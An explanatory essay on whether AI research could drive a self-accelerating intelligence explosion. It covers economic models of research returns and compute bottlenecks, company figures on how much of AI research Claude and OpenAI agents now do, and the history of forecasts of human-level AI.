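Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The sum runs over every environment a computer program could produce. *V* is how well the agent does in an environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more. The total score can't exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

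We can't tell from the score's ceiling how much room there is above people. An agent that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only a tenth as much as one that improves from 0 to 0.9, but it ends up ten times closer to the maximum than it was. A tiny advantage may also decide a contest. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the maximum but couldn't rule it out. He thought this century might see a technological explosion that deserved to be called a singularity.

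Machines have found proofs that mathematicians missed for decades, so people are probably not near the limit of what intelligence can achieve in mathematics. They may be much closer to it in some other fields. No forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the weather in detail several months ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow until they overwhelm the forecast.

### How quickly people put AI to use

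The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main limit lies outside the laboratory, in turning new methods into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Electric power took about forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

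OpenAI's October mathematics release fits their argument surprisingly well, because people absorbed the results much more slowly than the machine produced them.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than AI, but a weaker reason to expect the feedback loop to slow down. An AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. The loop would depend on outside adoption if developers needed revenue from customers or experience from real use. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of testing on public roads, but an AI researcher that mostly writes and tests software needs much less experience of that kind.

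Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In a November 2025 essay with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, they agreed that AI able to replace people at nearly all work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

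## Whether growing research effort can outrun harder problems and limited computing

The arguments for a sharp takeoff and for a slowdown both depend on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The two sides disagree about how large *r* is and whether it would stay that large if the supply of chips stopped growing.

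### How researchers estimate *r*

The values in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared research effort with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field every year, as a stand-in for the number of researchers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. They measured progress using earlier estimates of how quickly better methods had cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

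The percentage rate of improvement is *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*, where *E* is research effort and *A* is software quality. If that rate has been steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must have grown equally fast. So *λ* times the growth rate of *E* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*, and

*r* = *λ*/*β* = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if software quality doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

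The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is the only interval entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Computer chess has better records, because researchers can track programs' ratings over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, quotes an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs aren't language models, but the estimate below 1 should worry people who expect a sharp takeoff, because chess is the field with the best data.

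### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

Computing power grew very quickly during the years these estimates cover, so some of what looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* could therefore be well below its historical value. But the stock is now enormous, so a new method that depends on scale might still improve efficiency even if the stock stopped growing.

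Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to later stages of training and to the software that lets a model use tools.

Ideas also cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, a technique for training networks with many layers that drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers about language misses that work, but the omission distorts *r* only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, which leaves out universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so this measure overstates the growth of total effort and understates *r*.

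Ho and Whitfill also raise the deeper problem of how to measure ability. If greater intelligence helps research far more than additional researchers do, *r* is higher than the estimates. But if intelligence is a better measure of progress than efficiency, *r* may be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly.

### How much the speed depends on *λ*

Chan and colleagues' *λ* of 1.40 is probably too high. Ord notes that *λ* is at most 1 in the standard theory, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio *λ*/*β* is more reliable than either number alone. There is good reason to think so, because we can estimate the ratio from a steady trend, but the trend would look the same if both numbers were halved.

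So suppose *r* stays at 1.39 and *λ* is only 0.5. Then *β* is 0.5/1.39, or about 0.36, and the difference between them is 0.14. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.14), or about 91%, as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in pace needs log₂(10)/0.14 ≈ 23.7 doublings. Rounding up to 24, and starting as before with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.907²⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.907) ≈ 44 months

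The same calculation for other values of *λ*, with *r* unchanged, gives:

| *λ* | *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings needed | Gain in software quality | Months to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 9 | 512-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | about 4,000-fold | 23 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 86% | 16 | about 66,000-fold | 30 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 24 | about 17 million-fold | 44 |

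The value of 0.75 is the one that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses to estimate technological progress in general.

How much software improves may matter more than how many months it takes. Forethought's lowest guess was that software could improve a million-fold. If that guess is right and *λ* is 0.5, software would reach its limit before progress became ten times faster.

A value of *r* near the bottom of the language-model interval also changes the result greatly. If *r* is 1.07 and *λ* is 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes 51 doublings, or about seven and a half years.

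These figures leave out the jump in pace when a large AI workforce first starts work, which also depends on *λ*. With a *λ* of 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is hard to believe. With a *λ* of 0.5, progress would be about 32 times faster.

### How far research can run in parallel

Whatever the value of *λ*, the equation puts no limit on how fast progress can be, given enough researchers. In reality, even infinitely many brilliant researchers would be limited, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

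Philip Trammell, an economist, addresses this problem in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation he proposed earlier, in which the current quality of software limits the speed of research. Hiring more researchers brings progress closer to that limit, but only better software raises it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a more intuitive version. A growing workforce would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. Researchers added later would have less useful work to do in parallel, until they could do little but wait for experiments that have to run one after another. In effect, *λ* would fall as the workforce grew.

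Such a limit would mainly reduce the initial jump. Progress could still accelerate later if better software made each step quicker. Trammell's equation is harder to estimate than the one it would replace, so nobody knows where the limit lies.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, they may not have enough computing power to run the experiments they need. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion.

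Its force depends on how well additional thought can make up for missing experiments, for example by working out in advance which ones would fail. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company raises the computing power it uses per researcher by *σ*%. A high value means one can easily replace the other. A value of 0 means the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

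A common formula for combining the two is

effective effort = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

Here *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so effective effort cannot exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*). If *ρ* is −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32. Under this assumption, the same Forethought note gives a maximum speed-up in software progress of about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

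| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Effective effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |

The limits also depend on the equal weights in the formula. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. Ho and Whitfill therefore guess that the weight on computing power should be about two-thirds. With that weight, the limit of 32 falls to less than 8.

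Even an elasticity of 1, which sets no upper limit, makes a software-driven explosion less likely. If labour has a weight of one-third and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling labour raises effective effort by only a third of a doubling, so *r* is a third of its estimated value. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the other two also fall below 1. With equal weights, as in Forethought's simulation, the estimate for language models would be about 0.95.

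Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. When they counted all the computing power used for research, *σ* was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power. When they accounted for the size of the leading models, *σ* was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and would mean that labour can hardly replace computing power.

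The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Over ten years, its staff grows tenfold and, as computing gets cheaper, its computing power for experiments grows a thousandfold. Each researcher now has a hundred times as much computing power, so the company seems to have substituted computing power for researchers. But if the largest models also need a thousand times as much computing power as before, and only experiments near full size are informative, the company can run no more of these experiments than it could at the start, which is a tenth as many per researcher.

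The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments predict what will work at full size. Researchers can already forecast some properties of large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might improve those forecasts. But small experiments would have understated the value of the transformer.

Better algorithms don't automatically remove the shortage of computing. Forethought argues that they have made experiments more efficient in the past and could go on doing so. Chan and colleagues reply that better algorithms also make the leading models more efficient in the same proportion. Each improvement lets researchers run more experiments if they can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to experiment on models close to the best.

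### Long training runs and scarce data

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, a delay that Ord calls generation time. If research moved ten times as fast as it does now, three months would bring what now takes two and a half years, so the method used in a run would be badly out of date by the time the run ended.

Companies could shorten their training runs, or keep improving one model through later stages of training. More efficient training would also help, but a company would have to choose how to use the gain. If training became eight times as efficient, the company could produce a model as good as the old one in about 11 days, or take three months to produce a much better one. Faster cycles would therefore mean a smaller improvement in each cycle. Nobody has direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

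Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, if current trends continue, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems more capable than they are. Where software can check a model's attempts, as in mathematics and probably much of AI research, the model can learn from those attempts instead.

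Fields that must wait for results from the outside world may lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities and allow, as Chalmers did, for AI that improves at AI research but at little else. That could still be an explosion in AI research, but it would change the rest of the world far less.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

Cunningham and colleagues also show how a shortage weakens the loop by treating the loop as a chain in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which produces further improvements. The strength of each link is the percentage gain in output from a 1% gain in input, and the strength of the chain is the product of the strengths of its links. Existing algorithms also directly make new ones easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates if this direct effect and the strength of the chain add up to more than 1.

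Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and each of the two links is 0.9. The total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If some essential task still needs a person, more capable AI will bring fewer improvements, which weakens the second link. Halving that link reduces the total to about 0.7, and progress fades.

But the set of tasks that need a person can shrink. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Chan and colleagues report that the model includes both software and hardware, and that an explosion can happen in it even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation advances fast enough in both areas. This result shows only what is possible in principle, and there are no good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

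### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli's model shows how fast automation would have to be if only software improved. Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts that enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one, and so divides research into tasks that a given AI system either can or can't do. The system's capability is the share of tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much of that work it does with a fixed amount of computing power.

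If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, even unlimited computing power can multiply research output by no more than

1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

compared with people working alone. Here *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If *σ* is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and AI that can do 90% of the tasks speeds up research at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold.

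Raising capability lifts this ceiling without supplying any more AI labour. The same chips then have to cover a wider range of tasks. Raising efficiency supplies more labour, but eventually the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both to improve quickly:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share ÷ [(1 − *σ*) × growth of research effort] > 1

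Neither can make up for the other. Unlike most models of the loop, this one allows acceleration even if full automation never arrives, as long as the share of work that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining four measures of progress into a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff at leading companies has grown at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold, but the result depends heavily on which measure of progress is used. The fall in the price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, would give 1.36 on its own. The part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale would give about 0.1.

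The capability returns look higher, at about 3.5. Nobody publishes a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The calculation assumes each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people can still do.

That 60% comes from just 15 tasks that took skilled people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, so it is a weak basis for predicting when AI will manage projects that take months. Including tasks that took one to four hours cuts the capability returns to about 1.4, or to about 0.5 if *σ* is also 0.

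Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. With efficiency returns so close to 1, even a mild shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration. On the other hand, AI with better research judgement than any person counts in the model only as more efficient, when its judgement might be worth much more.

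### Experiments and company data that would help

Sudden changes could separate *λ* from *β*, which steady trends can't do. A company could give similar research problems to AI workforces of very different sizes, with the same computing power for experiments, and compare their progress. If a thousand agents achieved little more than a hundred did, *λ* would be low at that scale. The test would also show whether the gains level off, as Trammell expects.

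Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether thought can replace experiments by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power and measuring how many useful improvements they find. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This second test is directly relevant to Whitfill and Wu's two answers, but the largest runs are so expensive that few organizations could do it.

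Researchers could also test how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If most of the gains come from better data, an intelligence explosion becomes less likely, unless AI systems can produce and filter good data themselves.

Anthropic already has some records on hard-to-automate tasks. It has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only overall shares. If it published the full list and updated it regularly, Tadepalli could measure the human-only share directly instead of inferring it from 15 tasks.

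The most useful number to know would be the rate at which AI companies' models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Cunningham and colleagues also want a breakdown of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it in a standard form.

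## How much of AI research machines do now, and how much it speeds progress

The leading AI companies have published several figures on how far they have automated their own research. Readers of these figures can easily confuse the share of the work that AI does, how much faster that work goes, and how much faster AI progresses overall.

Suppose a researcher's project takes ten days. She spends one day choosing what to test, four writing code, four waiting for the experiment to run and one studying the results. If an AI system writes all the code in minutes, her own work takes two days instead of six, so she finishes it three times as fast. She still waits four days for the experiment, so the project takes six days instead of ten, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If better software produces only half of AI progress and extra computing power produces the rest, as in Forethought's simulation,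 progress as a whole is about 1.3 times as fast.

She could start a second project while she waits, but only if the company has spare chips for another experiment. A better coding system would hardly help her, because coding already takes almost no time.

### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a system that writes and runs programs. Anthropic counts the lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share a little, because the tracing has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

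Counting lines of code gives a trivial line the same weight as an important one. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

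Anthropic also measures AI's role in research as well as code, using a scale from Epoch AI. On this scale, AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came within five months. AI collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

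The company used its own models to rate AI's contribution, based on Slack messages and other internal records. If the models consistently overrated that contribution, the 26% would be too high, but the measured rise might still be correct.

Even an accurate share wouldn't determine the speed-up. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the staff would finish 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halved the time everything else takes, they would finish about 2.7 times as fast.

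### Where people still step in

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. These figures measure time, not results, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts in full.

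OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed somebody to intervene at least once. That is a lot of supervision, given that OpenAI's definition of an intern includes longer tasks. The company left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which might inflate the success rates if those tasks failed more often.

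High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its measures of agent activity.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he sees no upward trend in OpenAI's data on real research tasks. The rising success rates don't establish whether the agents have improved, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may have learned to give agents tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. They may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some real improvement.

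### Carrying out research and judging it

AI systems do best when somebody has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that a real model could be trained 52 times as fast. It is more informative to compare them with the results of a skilled person, who needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast.

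In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic's agents studied how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

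Research with no agreed score is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's finding that people still have to steer the research.

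Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement separately. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, showed several Claude models the work up to each of those moments, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether each answer was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

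These were moments when the person had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the test doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. The improvement over five months is still worth taking seriously, because choosing the next step is a large part of research.

### How much faster the work goes

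In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question sensibly covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, since AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic is unlikely to have spent that long on the job.

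Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. We have good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging how fast they work.

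METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The true speed-up could therefore be quite different from what staff report. METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. That possibility means a company shouldn't wait for full automation before it worries about acceleration.

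At Anthropic, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck, one of the delays that keep faster work from speeding up progress. An automated reviewer now reads each change too. Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website, so someone still has to catch the rest.

### From faster work to faster progress

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September the company again found no sustained doubling of its research speed.

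People disagree about how large a gain in individual productivity would double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate from Anthropic that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one the company observes, or about fortyfold if the observed gain is fourfold. The post's own guess is that having researchers work and think roughly five times as fast would be enough, and it reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times.

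Forethought's assumptions give a similar answer to the AI Futures Project's. If software produces half of overall progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the speed of thought, researchers have to think nine times as fast to triple it.

Anthropic's estimate is hard to reconcile with the others unless the real gain is well below fourfold. Redwood Research's main point is also that the gain is well below fourfold, since a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect much more powerful AI much sooner. If the true gain were 1.5-fold, ten times as much would be fifteenfold, which is still high but closer to the other estimates. The disagreement matters because the fourfold gain that staff reported is close to fivefold and far from fortyfold.

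### Whether progress has already sped up

Another approach is to look at how fast the finished models improve, ignoring what happens inside the companies. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before.

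AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused this change, because it came ten months before Claude Code was released, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that it coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more training by trial and error. A productive new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI.

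The acceleration may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures, and those three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none in the fourth, which is based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

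Mythos Preview, in April 2026, looked like a further jump. Anthropic estimates that progress on the index became 1.9 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, less than three months later. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos is a single model, and that its performance might be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, which a company can't repeat every few months.

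### How strong the loop has to be

AI progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large that speedup must be, using Epoch AI's index to measure AI capabilities.

Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in software efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate that software efficiency and total research effort, which includes experiments and the work of both human and AI researchers, have each roughly tripled every year. Since the two have grown equally fast, each 1% gain in efficiency requires about 1% more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

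The loop therefore sustains itself only if 0.065 points of extra capability bring at least 1% more research effort. For a whole point, the requirement is

1% ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the requirement if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time, and accept for the sake of argument that the benefit has since grown to fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. If the gain had been 15% per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive.

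They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. The real figure may be well below 9%, because staff probably overestimate their gains and because research needs more than human work. If the true gain over those 16 points was only twofold, the figure is about 4% per point. A loop this weak still speeds up progress, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

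### What would change the answer

The threshold is uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only the first stage of training, and a newer estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, so it would be misleading to update only the efficiency estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

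An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made research only 10% more productive, and the last eight multiplied that productivity by 3.6. The average gain is still about 9% per point, but the gain per point over the last eight is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues go slightly further, writing that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calculation, so their statement isn't separate evidence.

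A second method is to calculate what share of its research budget a company would have to spend on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. By older estimates, one more point on the index makes each AI researcher worth roughly 15% to 30% more, but total research effort rises only in proportion to that share. If the share is 10%, even a 30% improvement adds only about 3%. The share would have to be about half at the higher estimate, and the whole budget at the lower one. No company has published its share. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on work other than final training runs, mostly experiments, which suggests that the share was small then.

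The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that step falls to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient, and the other step limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results take little computing power to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of new models, where a proper test can require a large training run.

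That calculation leaves out money, which can drive a slower loop. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which produce better models. AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, though outside investors still pay for most of their spending. This loop can speed up progress even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, but new chips and data centres take time to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

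## Why the date is hard to predict

Nobody knows how strong the feedback loop in AI research is, so nobody can calculate when it might begin to sustain itself. People have nevertheless been predicting dates for more than sixty years.

### Early dates

Two predictions made in 1965 did not come true by their deadlines. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

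Vinge was more careful in 1993, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could still turn out to be right. People often confuse Ray Kurzweil's two dates. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge exchanging written messages with it couldn't tell it from a person. He expects the Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005.

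These predictions are about different events. "Any work" includes repairing a roof, which Good's machine wouldn't need to do. A machine might also pass as a person in conversation long before it could do research.

### The study of 95 predictions

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone had named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

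Predictions of when AI would arrive commonly differed by fifty years. Many people, including 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts, expected it 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to be exciting, but nobody will check the prediction soon.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing to forecasts of when AI will arrive. They also rejected the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

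The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people reached their predictions, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the criticism, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by what people worked on:

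| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. Of the groups compared, the people trying to build AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more than the others, or people who think AGI is near may be more likely to choose that career, but the groups are too small to tell which explanation is right.

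The database is also biased towards early dates, because someone with a startling prediction is more likely to publish it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions, and compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys tended to give dates about a decade later. For instance, the six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually early, but a survey from the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The belief that experts have always thought AI was just around the corner therefore comes partly from which predictions people remember.

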